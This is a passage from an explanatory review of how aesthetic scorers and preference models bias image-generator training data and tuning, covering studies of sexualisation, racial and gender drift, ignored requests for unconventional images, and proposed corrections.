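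*MONET* comes closest to providing the necessary models, with one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. It also reports an audit of about 5 million of the dataset's images, done with a vision-language model. The audit found mostly European and North American settings, many more adults than children or older people, and roughly equal numbers of men and women. Medium skin tones were the most common, with fewer very light or very dark ones. But the audit covers only the finished dataset, not the unfiltered images or either model's output, so it cannot show how filtering affected these proportions.

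*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* compares faces generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. These models differ in architecture, size and training data, so a difference between the faces could have many causes.

The size of any effect is hard to predict. Bias in the data has less room to affect the picture when the prompt is "an elderly fisherman" than when it is "a person", which leaves nearly everything to the model. Later tuning against a preference model can also change the effects of filtering. An easy first test would be to give both *MONET* models the same vague prompts and count the kinds of people and styles that appear. Isolating the effect of the aesthetic filter would require a third model, trained on data that had gone through every step except that filter.

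### When scorers select generated images

The web now contains many AI-generated pictures, and a scorer that favours them could select them for training the next generator. That generator's pictures would then go online and enter later collections. The LAION predictor may favour AI-generated pictures, though Baidu's evidence for this is weak.

Even a modest scoring preference for AI-generated images would greatly increase their share of a training set if selection were strict. Suppose 5% of a collection is AI-generated and those images score 0.5 standard deviations higher on average. If a developer kept the top quarter of the collection, AI-generated images would make up about 8% of the result. If the developer kept only the top 1 in 3,800, they would make up about 24%.

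*BlendFusion* describes earlier research on "Model Autophagy Disorder", in which image models repeatedly trained on their own output lose quality or diversity with each round of training unless they also receive enough new real images. Selection by score could speed up the loss of diversity, because each round would keep the kinds of pictures the scorer rates highest.

Many developers try to keep AI-generated images out of their training sets. Alibaba excludes pictures made by other AI models from Qwen-Image's training data because of their visual errors, distorted text and biases. According to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), Tencent uses automatic detectors and also drops entire sources that contain a high proportion of AI-generated images. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that developers drop whole sources because detectors that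 check one image at a time miss some AI-generated images.

A detector reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the example above, a detector that caught 90% of the AI-generated images would leave the rest at about 0.5% of the collection. The strictest filter would then raise their share to about 3%. That share could be higher if the images that escape detection are also the most polished.

Other developers add generated images on purpose. Generated images make up about 13% of *MONET*, including 5.9 million from the open generator Z-Image. To test their effect, the developers trained six smaller models on different mixtures of real photographs and generated images. The table shows FID, the measure of distance from real images, and a measure of how varied the pictures are.

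| Generated images in training data | FID (lower is better) | Diversity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 8.0 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 7.2 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 15.0 | 0.47 |

Making even a quarter of the training images real was enough to prevent the loss of quality and diversity. This is good evidence that generated images are not harmful in themselves, but the experiment covered only one round of training and did not use an aesthetic score to choose the images. The loop would involve many rounds, with the same preferences shaping the data each time.

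*BlendFusion* avoids generated images by rendering 3D scenes, which gives objects the correct shape and lighting. The LAION predictor gives these renders an average score of 4.50, compared with 5.79 for COCO, a widely used collection of ordinary photographs. *BlendFusion* also reports that SDXL, given some of the same captions, produced impossible furniture and illegible signs, but it does not include aesthetic scores for those pictures. Scoring both versions would show whether the predictor prefers the generated picture even when the render is more accurate.

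## What happens when a model is tuned to maximise the score?

Reward-guided optimisation changes the generator, or the noise it starts from, so that new pictures score higher, whereas a filter can only choose among existing pictures. Optimisation can continue long after the pictures have stopped looking better. This makes it useful for finding out what a scorer rewards, because the rewarded features become much more pronounced than they do under filtering. However, the size of the effect is a poor guide to what a filter would do to a training set.

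If a scorer rates one group's images 0.05 standard deviations higher than another's, a filter that keeps the top quarter of a collection would keep the favoured group's images only about 6% more often. But an optimiser that could switch a person to the favoured group without otherwise lowering the score might do so in every picture, because it favours any change that raises the score, however slightly.

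The test can also miss a preference. An optimiser starts from one picture and moves in small steps, so it may never reach some kinds of picture that would score highly. So a mild result doesn't prove that a filter using the same scorer would be neutral.

### Early tuning on the LAION score

In reinforcement learning, a generator makes pictures, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used the LAION predictor as one of its rewards. The paper says the predictor was trained on 176,000 human ratings, which is the number in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions alone, and notes that the highest-rated images mostly contained artwork.

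*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that calculates how each small change to the generator would change the score, then makes the changes that raise it. The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The method raised the LAION score more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning, which reached 7.4 after scoring 50,000 images. For comparison, about one web image in 3,800 scores 6.5 or higher on version 2 of the predictor.

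The animal pictures improved at first but eventually all became very similar. The predictor's formula helps explain why. The score is w·e + b, and the embedding e always has length 1, so the score is highest when e points in the same direction as w. Only one embedding does, and the formula doesn't include the prompt, so the ideal embedding is the same for a cat as for a horse. A generator may be unable to produce a picture with that embedding, and different pictures can have similar embeddings, but tuning still pushes the pictures for every prompt towards it.

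The average score that tuning maximises also does not reward variety, so tuning can make a model's images more alike. A filter with a cut-off of 5 avoids this because it keeps 600 million different images.

Tuning on other scorers changed the pictures in other ways. When Clark and colleagues tuned on HPSv2, the pictures generally became more colourful and less photorealistic. They consider such failures useful, because finding the gap between what a scorer rewards and what people want is the first step in fixing it.

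### How noise optimisation works

An image generator turns a grid of random numbers, called noise, into a picture. With the same prompt, different noise gives a different picture. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, leave the generator unchanged and search for the noise whose picture scores highest:

ε* = arg max R(G(ε, p), p)

Here ε is the noise, p is the prompt, G is the generator and R is the scorer. The search improves the noise step by step:

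ε(t+1) = ε(t) + η∇[K(ε(t)) + Σ λᵢRᵢ(G(ε(t), p), p)]

The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change in the noise that would raise the bracketed total fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The sum allows several scorers at once, each with its own weight λᵢ. The remaining term, K, keeps the noise realistic:

K(ε) = (d − 1) log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

where d is how many numbers the noise contains and ‖ε‖ is its length as a vector. K is highest when the length is √(d − 1), which is typical of random noise. For 10,001 numbers, that is 100. But K depends only on the length, so the noise can still turn in whatever direction the scorer rewards.

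In one demonstration, the researchers replaced the scorer with a formula that rewarded one colour and penalised the other two. The car in the picture changed colour first, then the background.

With real scorers, the method can improve pictures. People preferred its results to SDXL's almost twice as often as the reverse. But a picture with the highest possible score would probably exploit the scorers' flaws, so Eyring and colleagues stop after at most 50 steps and combine four scorers to reduce the influence of a flaw in any one.

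Magid and colleagues used the same method to study what individual scorers reward, optimising for one scorer at a time over 100 steps. This suits an audit, but it is more aggressive optimisation than Eyring and colleagues recommend.

### Sexualised images of women

For the first test, Magid and colleagues wrote prompts for full-body photographs of men and women, many of them doing everyday things such as eating a pizza, riding a bike or holding a book. Some prompts also named one of six racial or ethnic groups. The researchers ran an automatic classifier of sexual content on each picture before and after optimisation. The classifier has four levels, from neutral to high, and they counted every picture rated above neutral.

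Optimising for PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of pictures with sexual content by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. If 5% of the pictures of women had counted as sexual before optimisation, for example, about 24% would have counted afterwards. The largest rise for any combination of scorer and generator was 25 points, with PickScore and a version of PixArt-α.

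Because the classifier may flag women more readily than men in similar clothes, the researchers also measured bare skin, excluding the face, as a share of the visible person. With PickScore, this share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men, so such a bias alone can't explain the gap.

One possible cause is PickScore's training data, which came from a website where anonymous users typed prompts and chose the pictures they liked. Magid and colleagues cite earlier research that found child sexual abuse material in this dataset. If many users were seeking sexual pictures of women, PickScore could have learned to reward such pictures even when the prompt asks for something else.

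The LAION predictor also raised the rate more for women than for men on one of the three generators, SD-Turbo. This is relevant to Taylor and colleagues' warning that the predictor could contribute to sexual images of women. But the result comes from pushing the score upwards, and filtering training data by score might not have the same effect.

### Changes in perceived race

The second test used prompts that named an occupation but no race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Generators tend to produce little diversity from such prompts, so the researchers searched for starting noise that would give, for example, a Black female doctor. They then optimised this noise for each scorer and compared the person's perceived race before and after.

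The baseline replaces the scorer with a formula based only on fine detail in the picture. The formula rewards detail according to the paper's main text but penalises it according to the appendix. Either way, it uses nothing learned from pictures or ratings, so changes under the baseline show how far people drift without a learned preference.

The table shows how many people in each group the classifier labelled White after optimisation.

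| Scorer | Asian | Black | Latino | Average of the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93.2% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 83.7% | 80.5% | 64.1% | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 40.1% | 32.8% | 35.9% | 36.2% |
| PickScore | 30.6% | 8.0% | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| LAION predictor | 15.6% | 5.7% | 38.5% | 19.9% |
| Baseline | 15.0% | 10.4% | 33.3% | 19.6% |

The averages weight each group equally, although there were 461 Black subjects and only 78 Latino ones. Weighting each person equally instead gives 88% for HPS, 79% for ImageReward, 12% for the LAION predictor and 14% for the baseline.

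HPS and ImageReward are also the two models that ranked images of White people highest in the matched-image tests. Those tests showed a consistent order but not the size of the gap. The optimisation results don't show its size either, because even a small gap could have a large effect over 100 steps.

The LAION predictor and PickScore turned about as many people White as the baseline did. PickScore had the strongest sexualising effect but almost no overall bias towards White subjects, so one kind of bias in a scorer does not reliably predict another.

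Maximising the score also changed the gender of people in the images. ImageReward turned 38.6% of women into men and CLIP turned 25.8%, compared with 8.8% for the baseline. The LAION predictor turned 8.3% of women into men and 6.4% of men into women. The baseline for men turned into women was 3.1%, so the predictor might slightly prefer women.

The LAION predictor's mild results could partly reflect a weaker influence on the tuning. Magid and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for ImageReward and 5 for HPS. But the scorers use different scales, so these weights don't show how strongly each one influenced the model.

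The researchers also used the method to lower each score. This turned an average of 25% of non-White subjects White for HPS, 27% for the LAION predictor and 30% for ImageReward, compared with 11% for the baseline. Pushing a score hard in either direction can therefore change the subject's race, perhaps because the starting noise was unusual. But this cannot explain most of the 89.2% for HPS when the score was raised.

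### How reliable are the race labels?

Magid and colleagues used CLIP to classify the race of generated people. They took portraits of real people who had reported their own race and gender, and averaged the CLIP embeddings for each group. They then gave each generated person the label of the group whose average was closest. The categories are based on how people describe themselves, but the labels still depend on what CLIP responds to, which could include lighting, clothing or style as well as the face. The method also assigns everyone one of four races, even when none is a good match.

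The researchers aimed for equal numbers of people from the four groups, but the classifier labelled 1,114 of the 1,800 starting images White. Either the search for starting noise often failed or the classifier labels too many people White.

A further difficulty is that the LAION predictor uses the same version of CLIP as the classifier, so optimising its score directly changes the embedding that determines the race label. A softer or more painterly portrait could move closer to another group's average even if a human viewer would see the same person. This could help explain why the classifier labelled only 63.6% of White subjects as White after optimisation for the LAION score, compared with 90.3% for the baseline.

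These weaknesses make the exact percentages uncertain, but they are less likely to explain the gap of about 70 points between HPS and the baseline, since the same classifier labelled both sets. The simplest check would be to have people judge a sample of the pictures.

### Requests for an unattractive face

Mannering and colleagues had found that several preference models reward attractive faces. To test what happens when a user asks for the opposite, they gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and ran 20 steps of noise optimisation with HPSv2.1. They made 5,000 images with each generator and used an automatic predictor to rate attractiveness from 0 to 1.

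Before optimisation, PixArt-α followed the request, and its pictures had an average attractiveness of 0.15. Optimisation reversed this, raising the average to 0.87. HPSv2.1 receives the prompt along with the picture, yet its average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 as the pictures moved away from what the prompt described. SDXL-Turbo had followed the request less closely from the start, with an attractiveness of 0.49, which rose to 0.69.

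The test ran for only 20 steps, well within the limit that Eyring and colleagues recommend, although it used one scorer instead of four. Extreme optimisation alone therefore does not explain the reversal.

The word "unattractive" may have made the test harder, because HPSv2.1 builds on CLIP and may not distinguish well between "unattractive face" and "attractive face". Describing particular features in the prompt, such as a crooked nose or uneven teeth, would help show whether the model misinterprets the request or gives more weight to other qualities of the image.

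The attractiveness ratings are also imperfect. The predictor was trained on photographs, including the CelebA celebrity portraits, and matched CelebA's yes-or-no labels 81% of the time. It may rate a face higher because the picture has fewer visual errors. But a rise from 0.15 to 0.87 is large, and the example pictures show clear changes in the faces.

In a smaller test, the researchers ran 50 optimisation steps on 300 faces from PixArt-α, using prompts for attractive, unattractive and unspecified faces. Attractiveness rose for all three prompts. A classifier judged that 61 faces changed from male to female and only three from female to male, and nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. With the occupation prompts, by contrast, optimising for ImageReward turned many women into men. The effect on gender may therefore depend on the prompt as well as the scorer.

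Changing the generator itself had similar effects. Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 scores and a smaller face generator on PickScore. In both, average attractiveness tended to rise over three rounds of training. After tuning on PickScore, the faces were also younger and more feminine, and non-White faces often became White. Magid and colleagues found almost no overall pull towards White subjects with PickScore, so the shift towards White faces may depend on the generator or the tuning method.

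### Requests for dark, blurred or ugly pictures

Artists sometimes want pictures that most people would find unpleasant. In *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether preference models and generators respect such requests. The experiments support their argument against aligning generators to a universal taste.

The researchers began with 300 ordinary captions from the COCO photograph collection. For each caption, they randomly chose two to four aspects of a picture, such as clarity, brightness, lighting or emotion. They took descriptions of poor results on those aspects from an existing set of rating guidelines and had a large vision-language model work them into the caption. A request for a street scene might become a request for a murky, blurred one.

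Each generator made one picture from the ordinary prompt and one from the altered prompt. The vision-language model then judged which picture fitted the altered prompt better. Eighteen people labelled a sample of 40 images to check the model's verdicts. Its verdicts matched their labels 92% of the time, excluding ties.

The researchers next gave each preference model both pictures and the altered prompt. If a model's score reflects what the prompt asks for, the matching picture should score higher. The table shows how often this happened, excluding ties. BLIP, like CLIP, is a general model for matching images with text, and several of the preference models are built on one of them.

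| Model | Matching picture scored higher |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS, original version | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

HPSv3 usually gave the conventional picture the higher score, even though the user had asked for something else. The older and simpler BLIP and CLIP nearly always chose correctly, so the prompts were not too complicated. This suggests that training on people's preferences made the newer models weight general appeal more heavily than the match to the request.

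In most pairs, the matching picture was the one made from the altered prompt, so a model that always favoured ugly pictures would also have scored well. The high scores for BLIP and CLIP therefore don't prove good judgement in general, but the low score for HPSv3 shows a preference for conventional pictures.

This result bears more directly on filtering than the optimisation tests do, because it compares scores for existing pictures. If a developer used HPSv3 to filter captioned images, the filter could remove a deliberately murky photograph even when the caption described it perfectly. The LAION predictor, which Guo and colleagues did not test, takes no prompt, so its score can't depend on whether the blur in a picture was requested.

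### Which generators ignored the request?

Guo and colleagues compared ten generators, including several that developers had tuned from a common starting model. DanceFlux, for example, is a version of Flux Dev tuned mainly on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. The table shows HPSv3 scores for pictures made from the ordinary and altered prompts. Both were scored against the ordinary prompt so that the scores reflect conventional appeal. A low score in the third column means that the generator made an unconventional picture, as the user had asked. The last column shows how often the judge found that the altered prompt's picture fitted the request better than the ordinary prompt's.

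| Generator | HPSv3, ordinary picture | HPSv3, altered picture | Followed the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 56% |
| DanceFlux | 13.9 | 12.8 | 36% |
| Flux Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 | 78% |
| SDXL | 8.5 | 4.4 | 72% |
| Playground 2.5 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 58% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 71% |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 69% |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 99% |

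DanceFlux did worst. In 64% of cases, its picture for the altered prompt fitted the request no better than its ordinary picture did. Nano Banana, a closed model from Google, succeeded almost every time, which shows that the requests were possible to follow.

The comparison between DanceFlux and Flux Dev is the most informative, because DanceFlux is a tuned version of Flux Dev. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore made the altered pictures look more conventional, but the small drop in successful requests could easily be due to chance. Tuning on preferences therefore doesn't always make a model ignore the prompt.

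Flux Krea was also trained on preferences, but it followed more requests than Flux Dev. Its developers started from a rawer version of Flux and tuned it to their own taste, which included avoiding the "AI look". Either the starting model or the tuning could explain the result.

DanceFlux and Flux Krea also edited some of Nano Banana's successful pictures, using the altered prompts. Both made the pictures more conventional, and HPSv3 scores rose by 3.1 points for DanceFlux and 2.2 for Flux Krea. DanceFlux therefore tended to clean up a picture even when it started with a suitable image and an instruction to keep it ugly.

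### Negative emotions and real art

To test emotion separately, Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, trying to leave everything else unchanged. They scored both versions against a prompt that asked for the negative emotion. HPSv3 gave the angry face the higher score 19% of the time, the fearful face 32% and the sad face 44%. For BLIP, the figures were 96%, 79% and 95%.

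DanceFlux showed a similar pattern when it generated faces. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a face matched the requested emotion, it scored 0.61 for happiness but 0.27 for anger. Flux Dev scored 0.50 for happiness and 0.51 for anger. Tuning seems to have made happy faces somewhat easier to generate and angry faces much harder.

The researchers call this tendency towards cheerful pictures a form of ideological "censorship", even if no developer intended it. In their example, DanceFlux responded to an anti-war prompt with a clean picture that had a warm feeling. HPSv3 gave it 15.0, the highest score among five generators. The censorship claim is harder to assess than the emotion results because the researchers chose not to measure how critical a picture was, and instead published a large set of examples for readers to judge.

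Real paintings can also score badly. HPSv3 gave Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, even with a prompt that named its style, Fauvism, while Nano Banana's ordinary pictures averaged 12.1. About 10,000 real artworks scored lower than generated images, and some scorers ranked them below images from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Most preference models learned only from generated images, so photographs of paintings fall outside their training data. The low scores might reflect this more than a bias against the art. Guo and colleagues answer that, whatever the cause, tuning a generator on these scores would still make it less likely to produce such styles.

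### Is a conventional default good enough?

Developers have a reasonable case for tuning generators towards popular taste, because a short prompt leaves most of the picture open and they have to choose some default. Most people who ask for a cat on a sofa probably want a pleasant, well-lit picture, and the few who want a murky one can ask for it.

Guo and colleagues answer that their tests involve people who did ask for a picture that isn't pleasant, so a generator that still produces a pleasant one is overriding the user. They compare such a generator to a machine that sorts pineapples by the most popular flavour and throws away the sour ones, even when a customer has ordered one. They also suspect that some defaults protect the developer's reputation more than they help the user.

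The results suggest that developers can build a model that makes attractive images by default and still follows unusual requests. Flux Dev, Flux Krea and Nano Banana scored almost the same on ordinary prompts, between 12.1 and 12.2, but followed 56%, 78% and 99% of the altered requests, respectively.

Tuning also raised scores more on altered prompts than on ordinary ones. DanceFlux scored 1.7 points higher than Flux Dev on ordinary prompts but 3.7 points higher on altered prompts, where a higher score was the opposite of what the user wanted. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore raised its scores by about 1.7 points on ordinary prompts and 4.1 on altered ones. Ordinary pictures may have gained less because they had less room to improve.

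The argument from explicit requests does not settle what a generator should do when the user gives no preference. A popular style is easier to defend in that case, but it could still dissatisfy many people if tastes are as divided as they are over abstract art. A generator could also offer several styles for a vague prompt, but a model that has collapsed to one kind of high-scoring picture could offer little variety.

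## What corrections have been tried, and how well do they work?

The easiest corrections change only how developers use the scores. Others adjust the scores themselves, retrain the scorer, or stop relying on a single score.

### Selecting within categories

A single cut-off holds abstract paintings and cityscapes to the same score, and the LAION predictor almost always scores the abstract paintings lower. A developer can avoid this comparison by ranking each kind of picture separately and keeping the same share of each, much as Baidu samples images within categories. The table shows the results of both rules for the six WikiArt genres for which Taylor and colleagues give counts. The last column shows the result of keeping the top 4.3% of each genre, which gives about the same total as the single cut-off.

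| Genre | Images | Single cut-off of 6.5 | Top tenth of each genre | Top 4.3% of each genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 539 | 460 | 197 |
| Portrait | 14,112 | 693 | 1,411 | 605 |
| Landscape | 13,358 | 505 | 1,336 | 572 |
| Illustration | 1,902 | 11 | 190 | 81 |
| Nude painting | 1,923 | 3 | 192 | 82 |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 0 | 497 | 213 |

Keeping the top tenth of each genre gives 460 cityscapes and 497 abstract paintings, instead of 539 cityscapes and no abstract paintings. But the developer then discards 1,691 cityscapes that scored 6 or higher and keeps abstract paintings that all scored below 6. If most people really prefer the cityscapes, the average picture in the collection becomes less popular.

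Selecting images within each category often gives up little of the gain in average score that a single cut-off would achieve. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with the same spread in every category, and differences between categories account for a share b of the total variance. If both methods keep the same number of images, selecting within categories raises the average score √(1 − b) times as much as the single cut-off. With b = 0.2, that is 89% of the single cut-off's gain.

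However, the ranking within a category may be poor. In the music study by Zhang and colleagues, scores from SongEval matched human judgments on 71% of comparisons between genres but only 67% of comparisons within one. For jazz, classical and pop, the figure was between 64% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. On a second set of comparisons, labeled automatically rather than by people, SongEval ranked the right jazz recording higher only 45% of the time. Keeping the top tenth of each genre by such a score would preserve jazz's share of the data but might not select the best jazz. The same could be true of abstract paintings, about which people agree less.

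Someone also has to choose the categories. The Metropolitan Museum puts art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania in one department, which Taylor and colleagues call a vestige of the colonial category of "primitive art". A developer who kept the top-scoring tenth of that department's works could still lose nearly all the art from one continent.

Web images don't come with genre labels, so developers have to sort them automatically. For the Krea 2 image generator, Lee and colleagues used an algorithm to group similar images, then sampled from the groups to keep rare subjects in the training data. A particular athlete could still be left out, because pictures of athletes all fall into the same few groups. The researchers therefore ranked English Wikipedia articles by importance, kept the top 90% and removed subjects that can't be depicted. They searched their captions for the remaining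 5 million or so concepts and prioritized images that mentioned rare ones. This protects a subject only if it has an English Wikipedia article and the captions name it.

### Subtracting attractiveness from a score

Separating portraits from cityscapes does nothing about preferences among portraits. A scorer that favours attractive faces will still favour them when it compares portraits only with one another. Mannering and colleagues tried to remove this preference from four preference models by adjusting their scores. They looked for an adjusted score Ŝ that minimises

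L = ‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

Here S is the original score and A is the face's attractiveness, as estimated by an automatic predictor. The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The adjustment itself is simple:

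Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

If β₀ is −2 and β₁ is 1.3, the score of a face with an attractiveness of 0.9 drops from 12.0 to 11.5, while the score of a face with an attractiveness of 0.4 rises from 11.5 to 12.0.

The researchers generated 10,000 faces with each of five generators. For each generator, they used 1,000 images to find the two β values and the other 9,000 to test them. The table shows the correlation between score and predicted attractiveness before and after the adjustment.

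| Preference model | FLUX.2 | LongCat | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.24 → 0.03 | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.08 | 0.25 → 0.11 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.10 → −0.01 | 0.26 → 0.06 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| HPSv3 | 0.09 → −0.01 | 0.25 → 0.11 | 0.35 → 0.09 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.04 |
| MPS | 0.07 → 0.00 | 0.21 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.02 | 0.31 → 0.00 |

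For HPSv3 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. This implies that the adjustment removed about three quarters of the effect of attractiveness, and that the new scores still correlated at about 0.97 with the old ones. Ordinary regression could have removed the whole correlation on the calibration images. Mutual information can also detect a curved relationship, such as a penalty that applies only to the least attractive faces, but a formula with a single slope can't remove one.

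The main weakness is the attractiveness label. The researchers used the same imperfect predictor to supply A and to measure whether the correction had worked. If the predictor's estimates correlate with human judgments of attractiveness at q, and its errors are unrelated to the score, removing all dependence on the estimates would still leave roughly 1 − q² of the score's dependence on those judgments. If q were 0.7, about half would remain, even though the table would show zero.

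The predictor also has its own biases, as Mannering and colleagues acknowledge. If it rates one racial group as more attractive, the adjustment will lower that group's scores relative to the others. They warn that people could misuse such predictors to rank or profile others. Correcting for race, gender or age in the same way would require another label for each, and those labels would have the same problems.

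A developer would also need to recalibrate the adjustment for each source of images, and a web collection mixes thousands of sources. HPSv3's original correlation was 0.35 on faces from Stable Diffusion 1.5 but 0.09 on faces from FLUX.2, so a correction that suits the first would overcorrect the second.

The scores changed as intended, but the researchers did not check whether the adjusted scores agreed more closely with people's judgements of image quality, and they did not tune a generator on them. They also want attractiveness to count when a prompt asks for it, but a fixed subtraction can't adjust for the prompt.

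The adjustment doesn't change the preference data, so they think better data collection, such as asking raters about fidelity, would be a more lasting fix. People who spent longer on the survey tended to show less bias towards attractive faces, but this result was not statistically significant.

### Training the shortcut out

Retraining a scorer can reduce its use of a shortcut without an adjustment for each new image source. Zhang and colleagues did this with SongEval, whose preference for pop they had traced to its training data. Scorers usually learn by minimising the average of e, the squared difference between a predicted and an actual rating, but the researchers minimised the average of e³. A one-point error normally counts four times as much as a half-point error, and with this change it counts 64 times as much. A rule that works for most pop songs but fails badly on a few other songs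 is therefore less useful in training.

They also added a penalty based on each genre's accuracy:

L_group = (1/K) Σ wₖ(gₖ − μ)²

K is the number of genres, gₖ is the model's current accuracy on genre k, and μ is a running average of its accuracy on all songs. The weight wₖ is larger for genres where the model's accuracy has been far from average. The penalty is zero when the model predicts ratings equally well in every genre.

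The first change alone raised agreement with people's choices by 1.2 percentage points, the second alone by 1.8, and both together by 2.8. Agreement improved more within genres (from 66.9% to 70.3%) than between them (from 71.3% to 73.5%). The gain within genres matters for selecting within categories, because that method depends on the ranking within each category.

The results for individual pairs of genres were less consistent. After retraining, pop beat jazz exactly as often as it did in the human comparisons, but not always for the same recordings, and the model's accuracy on those comparisons fell from 88% to 85%. Jazz beat classical music too rarely, at the same rate as before retraining. Of the seven pairs that included jazz or classical, accuracy rose for three, fell for three and stayed the same for one.

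This may be partly because the penalty depends on accuracy, not scores. A model that reproduced every training rating perfectly would incur no penalty and still score jazz about a point below pop. If the ratings are unfair, or the jazz songs in the collection are unusually bad, only new data can correct the gap. The penalty also applies to unusually high accuracy, so a model could reduce the penalty by becoming less accurate on pop, although overall accuracy rose here.

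An image scorer could use the same method, but the LAION predictor would be a difficult case. Many of its training images have only one rating, so a large error may just mean that one volunteer disliked a picture most people would enjoy. Ordinary training squares each error, so a five-point error counts about six times as much as a two-point error. If the squared errors were then cubed, it would count about 244 times as much, and the least reliable votes would have the most influence on the model. The predictor's linear form also limits what retraining could change.

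Zhang and colleagues also point out that a model may use other shortcuts, such as loudness or the choice of instruments. Their penalty needs a genre label for every song, so it can only target a shortcut that someone has already identified.

### Describing pictures instead of grading them

Taylor and colleagues argue that any single number for aesthetic quality will be deeply flawed, and propose measures that describe a picture without rating its quality. A developer could then state that a collection favours, for example, photorealism or a particular visual culture. One of the paper's examples of a clearly stated aim is Tencent's Hunyuan-DiT, which its developers designed to handle Chinese visual elements better.

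AVA, the LAION predictor's largest source of training images, already includes style labels, which group its contests into 14 photographic styles such as motion blur and long exposure. The predictor's training data omitted these labels, so it didn't show whether a photograph was blurred deliberately or by mistake.

Guo and colleagues used AVA's labels to find out how a modern preference model treats photographs with deliberate features such as blur, grain or extreme exposure. They collected 2,928 of these pictures and gave each one two captions, one describing the content and style and the other only the content. They then used a generator to make a clean picture from the content-only caption.

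HPSv3 scored both pictures against the caption that asked for the unusual style, and gave the clean picture 5.9 points more on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and 13 for the look of degraded film. The labels therefore hold information that doesn't affect the score or even lowers it.

Rating aspects of a picture separately helps only if the ratings are not then combined into one score. VisionReward, a preference model, rates a picture on many aspects and combines the ratings into an overall score. Guo and colleagues object that it puts too much weight on brightness and cheerfulness, which penalises dark or sad pictures. A user or developer who could see the separate ratings might choose a dark picture on purpose, but a filter that used the overall score would remove it.

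AttriCtrl lets users set the strength of attributes such as brightness and detail. This gives them more control than a single score does, but it covers only a few attributes, and deliberate ugliness is not one of them.

Descriptions also have to be accurate. Taylor and colleagues would call the LAION predictor a measure of photorealism, which doesn't fit its high scores for many paintings. A developer who relied on that name would also be misled. Such errors are easier to find in descriptive measures, because people can usually agree on whether a picture looks like a photograph even if they disagree about whether it is beautiful.

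Taylor and colleagues admit that companies may have little reason to adopt this approach. A model is easier to advertise as the best than as the best for certain purposes. The researchers did not test whether descriptive measures help people choose models or get pictures they like better.

### Personal models and openly stated tastes

Another way to handle disagreement about taste is to stop averaging people's ratings. Suppose someone who loves fashion photography and someone who loves minimalist drawings rate three pictures.

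| Picture | First person | Second person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion photograph | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Minimalist drawing | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Softly lit portrait | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Krea argues against tuning generators on everyone's preferences at once. In its example, a scorer trained on the average ratings would choose a portrait, although each person has a clear favourite among the other two images.

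A personal model would learn what each user likes. Krea has announced this as a research aim for its future models, but gives no evidence yet that users benefit. Guo and colleagues mention earlier work that added a small personal module to a generator for each user, but note that it did not cover pictures with intentional flaws. Personalisation also cannot restore the images that a filter has already removed from the training data. A generator trained on almost no abstract art may not be able to produce it well, even if it has learned that a user wants it.

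A developer can instead choose one taste and say so. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* announces a generator tuned to Krea's own taste and describes it as "opinionated". The announcement reports that people preferred the model's pictures to those of earlier open models and liked them about as much as those of FLUX1.1 [pro], a closed model. This suggests that a model with a distinctive taste can still be popular. But the company was assessing its own product, and assessments like this usually pool many people's choices, so they can't show whether someone with unusual preferences was better served.

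The tests by Guo and colleagues offer some independent evidence that users keep more control with Flux Krea. It followed more unconventional requests than Flux Dev and was better at showing anger (0.65 out of 1, against 0.51), though slightly worse at showing fear (0.45 against 0.50). This may again be because it started from a rawer model, rather than because of the taste Krea chose.

Even when a developer states its taste openly, it is still the taste of a few people. Lee and colleagues collected the human judgements for Krea 2's preference tuning entirely in house, from people who knew the model's quirks, so the judges were company staff or close collaborators. Users gain variety only if other developers make different choices and people can tell the models apart.

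### Including more images of a group can also cause harm

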